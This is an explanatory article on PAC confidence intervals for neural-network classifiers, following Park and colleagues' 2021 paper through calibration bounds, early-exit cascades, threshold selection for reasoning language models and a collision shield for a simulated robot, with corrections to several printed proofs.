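# Sangdon Park's PAC confidence predictions for deep neural network classifiers

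## Classifier confidence and the intervals placed around it

PAC confidence prediction places an interval around a neural-network classifier's confidence, with a proven limit on the chance that any such interval is wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory. Sangdon Park, Shuo Li, Insup Lee and Osbert Bastani, of the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the method in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2021. The paper also uses the method to speed up image classification and to stop a simulated robot before it collides.

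### Confidence and calibration

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one label from a fixed list. The network's last layer produces a raw score for each label. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. If the raw scores for three labels are 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87.

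A softmax confidence of 0.87 means, on average, an 87% chance that the label is right only if the classifier is calibrated, which the softmax does not guarantee. A classifier is calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes with confidence t, a fraction t are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

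They found that the networks of their day failed this test, mostly because they were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that a large network soon labels almost every training image correctly, after which training keeps raising its confidence because doing so can still lower the training loss.

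*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were still slightly overconfident on data like their training data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image classifiers were instead right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older model with 81.8% accuracy had a gap of 3.8 points. Without measuring the error, a user can't tell whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, or assume that a newer or more accurate one has better confidences.

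Temperature scaling is the simplest repair, and it works well. It divides all the raw scores by a single number T before the softmax, and the user fits T on labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 instead of 0.87. The order of the labels stays the same, so the predictions do too.

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, sorts the held-out examples into them by confidence, and measures the share of correct predictions in each bin. It then replaces the confidence of each new prediction with the measured accuracy of the bin it falls in.

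A measured accuracy is only an estimate. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time in some bin, and only ten held-out examples land there. The chance that all ten are classified correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and in that case histogram binning assigns a confidence of 100% to every later prediction in the bin. The error disappears with enough data, but histogram binning doesn't show which bins have enough. Park and colleagues set out to address this with a guarantee that holds at any sample size.

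### From a count to an interval

The construction starts with a trained classifier, which stays fixed, and K bins. The user chooses the bins before looking at the calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples kept out of training.

The quantity to pin down is what the paper calls the true confidence. Park and colleagues begin with the usual version, the probability that the classifier is right on a random input with exactly the same confidence as x. Finite data are a poor guide to this, because confidence is a continuous number. If x has a confidence of 0.8731, the calibration set may not contain a single other example with that value. So they coarsen the definition. For an input x whose confidence falls in bin k, the true confidence is

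c(x) = P[ the predicted label is right | the confidence falls in bin k ]

where the probability is over a random labelled input from the distribution D that generates the data. This leaves one unknown number per bin, c₁ to c_K. These are the numbers that histogram binning estimates.

After coarsening, the m calibration examples in a given bin are independent draws, each with the same chance of being classified correctly, which is the bin's true confidence. The number classified correctly, s, therefore follows a binomial distribution, and estimating the true confidence is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from m tosses.

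Clopper and Pearson published an interval for this task in 1934. It consists of every candidate bias that the observed count does not make implausible. Let α be the failure probability the user will accept for this one interval. A candidate p is too low if a coin with bias p would give s or more successes with probability below α/2. It is too high if such a coin would give s or fewer successes with probability below α/2. The candidates that survive form an interval, and an identity between binomial sums and the Beta distribution gives its two ends:

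lower end = Beta⁻¹(α/2; s, m − s + 1)

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; s + 1, m − s)

Here Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the point below which a share q of the probability lies. The lower end is 0 when s = 0, and the upper end is 1 when s = m. Statistical software computes these quantiles directly. The formula is still in ordinary use, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the same formula.

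Statisticians call the interval "exact" because it is calculated from the binomial distribution itself, with no bell-curve approximation. The name is a little misleading, because counts are whole numbers and so the chance of covering the truth can't be made to equal 1 − α. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that the coverage is at least the stated level, whatever the true proportion. Often it is higher and the interval is wider than it needs to be, but for a guarantee that is better than an interval that is too narrow.

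A single interval misses its true value with probability at most α, but the user wants all K intervals to be right. The method therefore splits a total allowance δ evenly and computes each interval at α = δ/K. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most K × δ/K = δ. This holds whether or not the errors in different bins are related.

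For a new input, the user runs the classifier as before and looks up the interval for the bin that contains the classifier's confidence. The raw confidence only determines the bin, so the guarantee holds whether the network is overconfident, underconfident or erratic.

### Definition 2 and Theorem 1

Write Ĉ(x; Z) for the interval that a method returns for the input x after calibration on the set Z. In Definition 2, Park and colleagues call the method PAC if, for every distribution D,

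P over the draw of Z [ c(x) lies in Ĉ(x; Z) for every input x ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The construction above satisfies this definition for any δ and any calibration set size (Theorem 1). "Approximately correct" refers to the interval, since a bin's measured accuracy is within a known distance of its true accuracy, and "probably" refers to the draw of the calibration set.

The statement can hold for every input x, even though no calibration set could cover all possible photographs, because it depends on x only through its bin. Two inputs in the same bin have the same true confidence and the same interval, so the statement is either true for both or false for both. Covering every input therefore requires only K claims, one per bin, and the union bound already covers those.

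The number of examples in each bin is random, but the Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for any number. An empty bin gets the interval from 0 to 1, which always contains c_k. The proof in the paper's appendix needs a small repair. Its last formula bounds the probability that all K intervals miss, but the theorem requires a bound on the probability that at least one misses. The proof also replaces each interval with a symmetric one built from the longer of its two arms, so it proves the claim only for the wider interval. Applying the union bound directly to the event "c_k lies outside its own interval" fixes both problems, and the theorem holds as stated.

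The appendix also gives a looser definition, closer to the usual form in learning theory, that allows a fraction ε of inputs to go uncovered. The construction also satisfies this definition for any ε, because when it succeeds it covers every input.

The probability 1 − δ refers to the random draw of the calibration set. A user draws one set and computes K intervals from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K intervals contain the true confidences, and they remain correct for every later input because the true confidences are fixed numbers. Otherwise, at least one interval is wrong, and the user has no way of telling that this has happened. The guarantee assumes that the inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

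### A worked example

With K = 20 bins and δ = 0.01, each interval has α = 0.01/20 = 0.0005, split equally into 0.00025 for each end.

The interval is easiest to compute for a bin in which the classifier made no mistakes. A coin with bias p gives m successes in m tosses with probability p^m, so the lower end of the interval is the value of p at which p^m equals 0.00025, or 0.00025^(1/m). *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes this closed form for the extreme counts. The lower end is about 0.85 for m = 50 and about 0.992 for m = 1,000, while histogram binning would assign a confidence of 100% in both cases. The table adds two bins with a measured accuracy of 90%.

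| Correct predictions | Examples in the bin | Histogram binning | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.992 to 1 |
| 45 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

With 50 examples in a bin, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a classifier that gets almost a third of such inputs wrong. For the interval's lower end to reach 0.99, the bin needs 826 examples with no errors.

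Covering 20 bins at once instead of one widens the intervals only modestly. For 50 correct out of 50, the lower end falls from 0.005^(1/50), or about 0.90, to 0.85. Dividing the data among many bins has a larger effect. Doubling the number of bins leaves about half as many examples in each, and the width of the intervals depends mostly on how many examples each bin has.

### A bin's average and a single image

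The interval bounds the classifier's average accuracy over a bin of images, and it can be wrong about the chance of a correct label on a particular image. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time on half the images in a bin and 81% of the time on the other half, so its accuracy over the whole bin is 90%. An interval from 0.86 to 0.93 contains that average, as the theorem guarantees, but it doesn't contain the chance of a correct label for any image in the bin, which is either 0.99 or 0.81.

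Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them do have cancer, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. They call the resulting error the grouping loss. They also prove that binning increases it, because a bin combines inputs with different confidences. Park and colleagues' method accepts this extra mixing because it needs groups of inputs in which to count correct predictions.

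Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated how much mixing occurs in practice by taking predictions of similar confidence, dividing them into regions according to the network's internal representation of the image, and comparing the accuracy of the regions. They tested 15 pretrained image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Recalibration did not reduce this loss, and one recalibrated network was strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet images, they found little or no grouping loss. This is mildly reassuring for using bin averages on ordinary photographs, though their estimate is a lower bound and could miss differences within the chosen regions.

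*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows why an interval for the chance that the label on a particular image is right can't generally be narrow without assumptions about the data. The paper considers a yes-or-no outcome, which here can be "the label is right", and intervals that must contain the outcome's probability given the input at a chosen rate, averaged over inputs, whatever the distribution. If no single input has positive probability, the intervals must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, at the same rate. When that rate is high, they can't be narrow unless the outcome is nearly certain.

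Barber uses this to derive a lower bound on the average length of the interval that does not depend on sample size. If the classifier were right with probability 0.9 on every input, intervals with 99% coverage would have an average length of at least 0.95, even with unlimited data. By contrast, 1,000 examples give an interval from 0.86 to 0.93 for a bin, and bin-level intervals shrink as data accumulates. The bin-level guarantee is much weaker than what a user might want for one patient or one photograph. A user who needs a stronger guarantee has to add assumptions, for instance that similar images have similar chances of being labelled correctly.

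### The ImageNet test

Park and colleagues tried the intervals on ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier. They took 20,000 images from the ImageNet validation set for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and used 20 bins and δ = 0.01, the same values as in the worked example.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). This metric groups test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If half the predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and confidence equals accuracy in every other bin, the ECE is 0.05.

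The raw outputs of ResNet101 had an ECE of 4.79%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.66%, and histogram binning to 0.99%. Guo and colleagues had found temperature scaling more effective on ImageNet with a similar network of 152 layers, where it reduced ECE from 5.48% to 1.86% and histogram binning reduced it only to 4.36%. The results probably differ because Guo and colleagues binned the scores of each class separately and then recombined them, which spreads the data over a thousand small problems, while Park and colleagues binned only the confidence in the predicted label.

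An interval has no single ECE, so Park and his coauthors computed a range. For the low end, they used the point in each bin's interval closest to the bin's accuracy on the test images, and for the high end, the point farthest from it. The range was 0 to 3.76%. The low end is zero because the test accuracy lay inside the interval in every bin that contained test images. The high end uses the worst point in every interval, so it mainly reflects how wide the intervals are. It doesn't show that the intervals did worse than temperature scaling, because temperature scaling's 1.66% includes no allowance for sampling error.

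This single split is weak evidence for the theorem, because checking that all 20 intervals hold in 99% of cases would take many fresh calibration sets. The proof does not depend on the experiment. More usefully, the experiment shows that 20,000 labelled images are enough to make the intervals fairly narrow on a realistic network. Repeating it with 2,000 calibration images produced visibly wider intervals.

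## Faster inference with a bound on added error

The Clopper-Pearson interval can also bound the accuracy a network loses when it skips part of its computation. Park and colleagues motivated this with two image classifiers. AlexNet is fast but mislabels 43.45% of ImageNet images, while the slower ResNet152 mislabels 21.69%. A cascade tries to get most of AlexNet's speed and most of ResNet152's accuracy. It gives AlexNet's answer when AlexNet's confidence is above a threshold and runs ResNet152 otherwise, but the threshold is difficult to choose.

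### The cascade and its error limit

In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, the fast classifier is a branch that splits off partway through the full network. The two share the early layers, so running the full network on an image after the branch repeats little computation. Park and his coauthors trained the full network first, then froze the shared layers and trained the branch on the same images.

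An image exits early if the branch's confidence is at least a threshold γ. A lower threshold saves more time by letting more images exit early, but the branch then classifies harder images. A cascade can have several branches, each with its own threshold, and an image exits at the first branch whose confidence meets its threshold.

The user sets a tolerance ξ for the added error, which is the cascade's error rate minus the full network's. If the full network mislabels 22% of images and ξ = 0.02, the cascade may mislabel up to 24%. The algorithm looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the added error within ξ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

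### Why only disagreements matter

If an image doesn't exit early, the cascade gives the full network's answer, so it adds no error. If the image exits early and the branch picks the same label as the full network, the answer is again the same. Only images that exit early and on which the two disagree can change the error rate. For a cascade with one branch, define

e = P[ the image exits early, the labels differ, and the branch is wrong ]

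e′ = P[ the image exits early, the labels differ, and the full network is wrong ]

The added error is e − e′. Subtracting e′ accounts for images on which the full network would have made a mistake. If the early exit and the full network are both wrong, with different labels, the image counts in both terms and cancels out. With M classifiers, counting the full network, each of the M − 1 early exits has its own pair e_m and e′_m, and the added error is the sum of the differences e_m − e′_m.

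Each term is the rate of early exits with disagreement, multiplied by an error rate on those images. The algorithm therefore computes three Clopper-Pearson intervals from the calibration set: one for the rate of such exits, one for the branch's accuracy on them, and one for the full network's accuracy on them. Each may fail with probability δ/3, or δ/(3(M − 1)) with more branches, so by the union bound all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Constraint (6) in the paper then takes the worst case. In terms of error rates, it should read

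(highest exit rate × highest branch error) − (lowest exit rate × lowest full-network error) ≤ ξ

All of these quantities depend on the threshold γ, so a line search recomputes them at different values of γ and returns the lowest value that satisfies the constraint. With several branches, the algorithm sets the thresholds in order, making each as low as the running total of error allows. The earliest exit, which saves the most time, therefore gets the first share of the allowed error.

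### A worked example

Suppose a network has one early-exit branch and is calibrated on 20,000 images, with δ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.02. At some threshold, 6% of the images exit early with a label that differs from the full network's. On these images, the branch is wrong 65% of the time and the full network 40%. The two error rates must add up to at least 100%, because at most one of two different labels can be right.

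| Quantity | Count | Estimate | Value in the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early exits with disagreement | 1,200 of 20,000 | 6% | 6.5% for e, 5.5% for e′ |
| Branch wrong on these | 780 of 1,200 | 65% | 69.0% |
| Full network wrong on these | 480 of 1,200 | 40% | 35.9% |

The estimated added error is 0.06 × (0.65 − 0.40), or 1.5%, which is within the tolerance, but the bound is about 4.5% − 2.0%, or 2.5%, which exceeds it. The search therefore rejects this threshold and uses a higher one, at which fewer images exit early.

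Part of the gap between 1.5% and 2.5% is avoidable, because the bound uses an exit rate of 6.5% in one term and 5.5% in the other, and the rate can't be both. A more direct calculation gives each calibration image a score of +1 if the cascade is wrong and the full network is right (720 images), −1 in the opposite case (420 images), and 0 otherwise. The average score is 1.5%, and a bell-curve approximation puts its 99% upper limit at about 1.9%, which would pass.

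### Problems in the printed proofs

This report's line-by-line check of the printed algorithm and its proofs revealed three problems, which do not come from a published correction.

The simplest problem is a mistake in constraint (6). The paper's intervals are for accuracy, but the constraint multiplies them as if they were error rates. With the numbers above, the printed formula gives about −0.5%, so the threshold passes. A less accurate branch would make the constraint easier to satisfy. The fix is to replace the accuracies with their complements, so that the highest error rate is 1 minus the lowest accuracy. The experiments presumably used the correct version, because the printed one would have let almost every image exit early, which did not happen.

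Theorem 2, which states the guarantee, has a more serious problem. Its proof is sound for a threshold fixed in advance, but the search tries many thresholds on one calibration set and returns the lowest that passes. A threshold whose true added error is slightly above ξ can pass by luck with probability up to δ, and trying many thresholds creates more opportunities for such a false pass. These opportunities are far from independent, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their images, but the proof does not bound the combined probability of a false pass.

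One standard fix is to choose a list of thresholds in advance and search it from the top. The search starts at the highest threshold, where nothing exits early, and moves down until the bound first exceeds ξ. It returns the last threshold that passed. The highest truly unsafe threshold on the list depends on the data distribution, not on the calibration set, and it passes with probability at most δ. The search can return an unsafe threshold only if this one passes, so the probability of returning one is also at most δ, however long the list is.

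Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) use a rule of this kind in *Fast yet Safe*, requiring the bound to hold at every higher threshold. They assume that the risk is monotone (the added error never falls as the threshold goes down) and derive this from later exits being more accurate on average. That doesn't quite follow, because lowering the threshold moves one band of images to the early exit, which could be more accurate than the later exit on those images. But the argument above doesn't need monotonicity when the list of thresholds is finite. Without it, the search may stop too soon and lose some speed, but the guarantee still holds.

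The other repair is *Learn then Test*, a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, and it corrects for testing many hypotheses at once. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, this would raise the bound in the example from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Another correction, which raises the bound less, tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. On a finite list, this amounts to searching from the top.

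Theorem 3 states that, with one branch, the algorithm finds the fastest cascade whose added error is at most ξ. Its proof shows only that any other threshold satisfying constraint (6) is higher and therefore no faster. A lower threshold can fail this constraint, which is based on estimates, and still have a true added error of at most ξ. In the worked example, the rejected threshold would be such a threshold if its true added error were 1.5%. The algorithm is therefore optimal only among thresholds that satisfy the constraint.

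### Speed and error on ImageNet

Park and his coauthors tested the cascade on ResNet101, with one branch a quarter of the way through the network. They split the ImageNet images as in their test of the intervals and set ξ = 0.02. The paper gives δ = 0.001 for the comparison, but their conference slides give 0.01. The full network's error on the test images was 22.32%, so the limit for the cascade was 24.32%.

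| Method | Error | Operations per image (billions) | GPU time (µs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 22.32% | 7.83 | 2.95 |
| Softmax threshold | 22.34% | 6.60 | 1.78 |
| Temperature-scaled threshold | 22.22% | 6.83 | 1.81 |
| Histogram binning | 24.54% | 4.62 | 1.19 |
| Method with intervals | 23.26% | 5.33 | 1.34 |

The method with intervals needed 32% fewer operations than the full network and less than half the GPU time. It added 0.94 percentage points of error, below the allowed 2, because it must be conservative to guarantee the bound. This margin shrank when the calibration set was larger and grew when δ was smaller.

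The softmax baseline set the threshold at 1 minus the permitted error rate, or about 0.76. This is very cautious because it requires every early exit to meet an accuracy that the cascade needs only on average, so most early exits are more accurate than necessary. The temperature scaling baseline applied the same threshold to recalibrated confidences. According to *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, these baselines did not improve inference time, but the table shows savings of 16% and 13% in operations and about 40% in GPU time.

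Histogram binning, here the same search with estimates instead of interval ends, was the fastest method but exceeded the limit by 22 images in 10,000, which is too few to rule out chance. A stronger argument against it, which doesn't depend on this run, is that accepting any threshold with an estimate just inside the limit leaves no room for sampling error, so the true value will often be outside.

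### Later work on early exits

CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), by Schuster and colleagues (2022), lets a language model skip its remaining layers when confidence at an intermediate layer is already high. Jazbec and colleagues describe it as the first use of risk control for early exits in language modelling. Risk control means choosing a threshold on calibration data so that an average loss stays below a limit. CALM used Learn then Test, testing thresholds in a fixed order on about 8,000 calibration examples.

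Jazbec and colleagues replaced the statistical bound with a tighter one and reran CALM's summarisation and question-answering experiments with 100 and 1,000 calibration examples. Their version skipped more layers under the same guarantee, and the advantage was largest with 100 examples. One reason is that CALM set negative losses to zero, so cases where the early exit was right and the full model was wrong did not offset the early exit's added errors. In the worked example above, this would raise the added error from 1.5% to 3.6%.

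They also tested four early-exit image classifiers on ImageNet with only 100 calibration images. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.1, the classifiers ran about 46% fewer layers on average. A weaker guarantee, which limits the added error only on average over calibration sets, raised this reduction to about 61%. These savings can't be compared directly with the 32% from 2021, which measures operations rather than layers and was obtained with a tolerance of 2 points and a much smaller δ. Jazbec and colleagues also used a single threshold for all exits, whereas the 2021 algorithm allows one for each.

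They describe their work as the first to apply risk control to early exits in image classification. That is wrong if "risk control" is meant in its general sense. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, their "performance gap risk" is exactly the added error that Park and his coauthors had bounded on ImageNet three years earlier. They cite a 2020 paper by Park on prediction sets but not the 2021 paper. The claim is more defensible if it refers only to the named risk-control frameworks. Their rule also deals with the selection problem that the proof of Theorem 2 leaves open.

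*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses early exits for a different purpose, which is to protect a language model from misleading material in its prompt, such as wrongly labelled examples. Later layers tend to pick up the bad examples, so stopping early can improve the answer. If no layer is confident enough, the system uses the model's answer without the added material. The tolerance limits how much worse the system may be, on average, than the model without that material.

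The risk is not monotone in this setting, so they chose Learn then Test. To keep the negative losses, they rescaled the loss from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, and rescaled the tolerance to match. In nine tasks, this gave speedups of more than 50% over earlier approaches.

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, replace the fixed threshold with a set of candidates, which they treat as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. The reward rises with the confidence and estimated reliability of the answer and falls with the number of layers used. They report speedups of 1.7 to 2.1 times with a performance loss below 2%. The system adapts to new data without labels, but it does so using a trained network's estimate of each answer's reliability, whereas the 2021 method counts actual mistakes.

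### When a language model should reason at length

*PAC Reasoning* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to models that can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It pairs a slow "thinking" model with a faster one that answers directly. The faster model answers first, and a score measures how uncertain that answer is. If the score is below a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, it uses the thinking model. The guarantee has the same form as in 2021. With high probability, the average loss relative to the thinking model is at most a chosen tolerance.

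For questions with checkable answers, the loss is 1 if the faster model is wrong and the thinking model is right, and 0 otherwise. As in CALM, the loss does not go below 0 when the faster model does better. This makes the risk monotone, because leaving another question to the faster model can never reduce the total loss. The threshold search starts with the thinking model answering everything and stops at the first failure, which the paper proves valid by the one-chance argument above.

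On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a system of two small Qwen3 models had an average loss of 2.06% over 100 runs, within the 3% tolerance. It called the thinking model on 21% of the questions and saved 38% of the tokens. Choosing the threshold from the estimated loss alone, with no margin for sampling error, saved 62% of the tokens but raised the average loss to 3.51%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with a tolerance of 8%, the average loss was 9.6% without the margin and 6.2% with the full method. Because these results are averages over 100 runs, they are much stronger evidence against omitting the margin than the single ImageNet run.

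The bound in these experiments is weaker than a Clopper-Pearson interval in that it rests on a bell-curve approximation, which becomes accurate only as the sample grows. *PAC Reasoning* also notes that this approximation covers the error from resampling a given calibration set, and that the error from drawing the set itself needs separate treatment. An earlier system for language models used as judges, *Trust or Escalate* by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), is closer to the 2021 method in this respect because it combines exact binomial bounds with testing in a fixed order.

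All these guarantees hold on average over questions. A user might prefer a conditional guarantee, which would hold for each kind of question separately. *A note on the impossibility of conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language models* (Zeng, 2025) gives an impossibility result for conditional guarantees, which resembles Barber's result on intervals for single images.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, remove the need for a calibration set. The system learns the threshold as questions arrive one at a time. It can measure the fast model's loss only when it also runs the thinking model, so it runs both on a small, random share of the questions it would otherwise leave to the fast model. It gives those observations extra weight to make up for the losses it didn't measure.

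For each candidate threshold, the system keeps an imaginary gambler's account that starts at 1. The account grows when the observed loss is below the tolerance and shrinks when it is above. If the threshold is unsafe, the bets are unfavourable on average, and the chance that the account ever reaches 1/α is at most α, the permitted failure probability. The system uses a threshold only after its account and those of all more cautious thresholds have reached 1/α. Because the bound on this chance covers the account's whole history, the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously.

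On Magpie, a set of general instructions, this system sent 19% of the questions to the thinking model and saved 41% of the tokens with a tolerance of 8%. The original PAC Reasoning method, calibrated on harder questions, saved almost nothing there. When the questions grew harder over time, the original method exceeded its tolerance, while the new one stayed within it. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for changing data, but it bounds a weighted average of past losses and needs a more cautious rule. They recommend the faster rule for practical use. Its proof assumes that the questions keep coming from the same distribution, so only experiments support its success on changing data.

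Neither *PAC Reasoning* nor Yu and colleagues cite the 2021 paper. Both build on Learn then Test.

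## Safe robot planning with a bound on unsafe runs

In the last application in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, a robot navigates indoor spaces using camera images. Its fallback is to brake, much as a cascade falls back on a slower network when its early branch is unsure. The Clopper-Pearson interval limits how often the robot brakes too late.

### The shield policy

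The robot follows a learned policy, a neural network trained to steer it towards a goal, but it sometimes hits obstacles. It also has a braking policy that brings it to a stop. Braking prevents a collision only if it starts early enough, so Park and his coauthors call a state recoverable if the robot can take one more action from the learned policy and then brake without a collision.

The robot could check this by simulating the action and the braking if it knew its exact state, but it has only a camera image. A second network therefore assigns each image a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the state is unrecoverable. The shield policy follows the learned policy while the score is below a threshold γ. Once the score reaches γ, the robot brakes and the run ends.

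A higher threshold means fewer unnecessary stops and more collisions. The algorithm looks for the highest threshold at which at most a fraction ξ of runs are unsafe. Theorem 4 states that the returned threshold meets this limit with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.

### Why runs without the shield are enough

Each candidate threshold does not need its own test runs with the shield switched on, because the shield changes nothing until it brakes.

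Take one starting position and compare the run with the shield to the run without it. The simulator is deterministic, so the two are identical up to the moment of braking. If the robot brakes at or before the first unrecoverable state, it stops safely, because the previous state was recoverable and so one more action followed by braking was safe. A shielded run can therefore become unsafe only if the learned policy, from the same start, reaches an unrecoverable state and the network misses the first one. This gives bound (8):

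unsafe rate with the shield ≤ unsafe rate of the learned policy × miss rate

Here a run of the learned policy counts as unsafe if it reaches an unrecoverable state. The miss rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the network scores the image from the first unrecoverable state below γ. Both factors come from recordings of the learned policy alone, and the network can score the saved images once and reuse those scores for every threshold.

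The true unsafe rate is often lower than the bound. The network may raise an alarm earlier in the run and stop the robot before it reaches the image the network would have missed. The learned policy may also keep the robot safe after a miss.

One step of the printed proof wrongly assumes that the images from the first unrecoverable state have the same distribution with and without the shield. Early alarms remove some runs, which can change the distribution. Comparing runs from the same start avoids this assumption and gives the same bound.

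### Choosing the threshold

The algorithm computes two Clopper-Pearson intervals, each with failure probability δ/2. One covers the learned policy's unsafe rate, and the other covers the detection rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Constraint (9) combines the unfavourable ends:

(highest unsafe rate) × (1 − lowest detection rate) ≤ ξ

Raising γ can turn detections into misses but never misses into detections. The true miss rate, the number of misses in the calibration set and the upper limit computed from that number therefore never fall as γ rises. As in the repaired search for the cascade, the search has only one chance to return an unsafe threshold, and it does so with probability at most δ. The algorithm needs no change here, though the proof of Theorem 4 doesn't discuss the search.

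In the paper's experiment, the learned policy was unsafe in about 70% of runs. With ξ = 0.1, the miss rate can be at most 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The table shows how many misses the constraint allows at δ = 0.01 if exactly 70% of the calibration runs are unsafe.

| Calibration runs | Unsafe runs | Upper limit on the unsafe rate | Misses allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 14,000 | 70.9% | about 1,850 (13.2%) |
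| 200 | 140 | 79% | 7 (5%) |

With 20,000 runs and 1,850 misses, the estimated bound on the unsafe rate is 9.25%, and the intervals raise it to about 9.95%. As in the cascade, a direct count would be slightly tighter, giving an upper limit of about 9.7% on the share of runs with a missed unrecoverable state. With only 200 runs, the network has to be far better than 14% to pass, so the robot stops much more often.

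### The first unsafe state or the first unrecoverable one

The argument for bound (8) depends on the first unrecoverable state, which the proof in the appendix also uses. But the main text defines both factors by the first *unsafe* state, and the appendix on data collection also takes the calibration image from that state.

The first unsafe state and the first unrecoverable state are the same only if "unsafe" includes every state from which the robot can no longer continue and then stop safely. If "unsafe" means an actual collision, the first unrecoverable state comes earlier, by one step for a robot that can stop at once and by more for a robot with a long stopping distance.

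In the second case the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the robot needs three steps to stop, and the network detects an obstacle only on contact. The network raises an alarm on every collision image, so its measured miss rate is zero. With 14,000 such images, the computed bound is about 0.03%. But every alarm comes too late, and the robot still collides in 70% of runs.

The repair takes little work in a simulator. At each state of a recorded run, the user simulates one more action followed by braking, and saves the image from the first state where this ends in a collision. The number of runs that contain such a state is also the count needed for the first factor.

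A user could instead test the finished shield on fresh runs and count the collisions, which requires no definition of recoverability. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a Clopper-Pearson interval in this way to certify a policy whose inner workings are unknown. It resets the simulator to a new random state before each run so that the outcomes are independent. At δ = 0.01, 44 runs without a collision are enough to certify an unsafe rate of at most 10%, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. But unlike bound (8), this test needs a new set of runs for each new threshold.

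### The AI Habitat experiment

Park and his coauthors tested the shield in AI Habitat, an indoor robot simulator, using the learned policy that comes with it. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles such as furniture. They trained the recoverability network on 500 runs of up to 100 steps and calibrated it on another 20,000 runs, with ξ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

They compared the method with three simpler rules. The naive rule sets the threshold at 0.5. The ξ-naive rule sets it to ξ, the tolerated unsafe rate, so the robot brakes as soon as the score reaches ξ. The third rule uses histogram binning, as in the cascade test.

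The method with intervals reached the required safety rate of 90%, compared with about 30% for the learned policy alone. The naive rule did not reach the required rate. The ξ-naive rule looked adequate at some settings but failed at ξ = 0.03. It has no good justification, because it treats a score for one image as a rate over whole runs, and that score may not be calibrated.

The robot was safer with the shield but reached the goal less often, which the paper attributes to how often the learned policy is unsafe. The design also limits how often the robot can reach the goal safely, whatever the threshold. The shield prevents collisions by stopping the robot, and a shielded run that reaches the goal without braking is identical to the unshielded run from the same start. The robot can therefore reach the goal safely only in the 30% or so of runs that were already safe without the shield.

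Histogram binning had similar safety and success rates, as expected with 20,000 runs, because the intervals in the worked example add only 0.7 percentage points and the slack in bound (8) protects both methods. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the intervals matter in practice at this sample size. Their benefit is the guarantee, and they make more difference with less data. In further tests, the safety margin changed with the calibration set size and δ as in the cascade.

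The experiment measured safety directly on whole runs, so the confusion over unsafe and unrecoverable states doesn't affect these results. The results suggest that the alarms usually came early enough in this simulator.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies to the simulator that produced the runs, and the paper explicitly leaves aside the transfer to a real robot. The dynamics must be deterministic. Otherwise, two runs from the same start can diverge before the robot brakes, and a state may be recoverable only with some probability.

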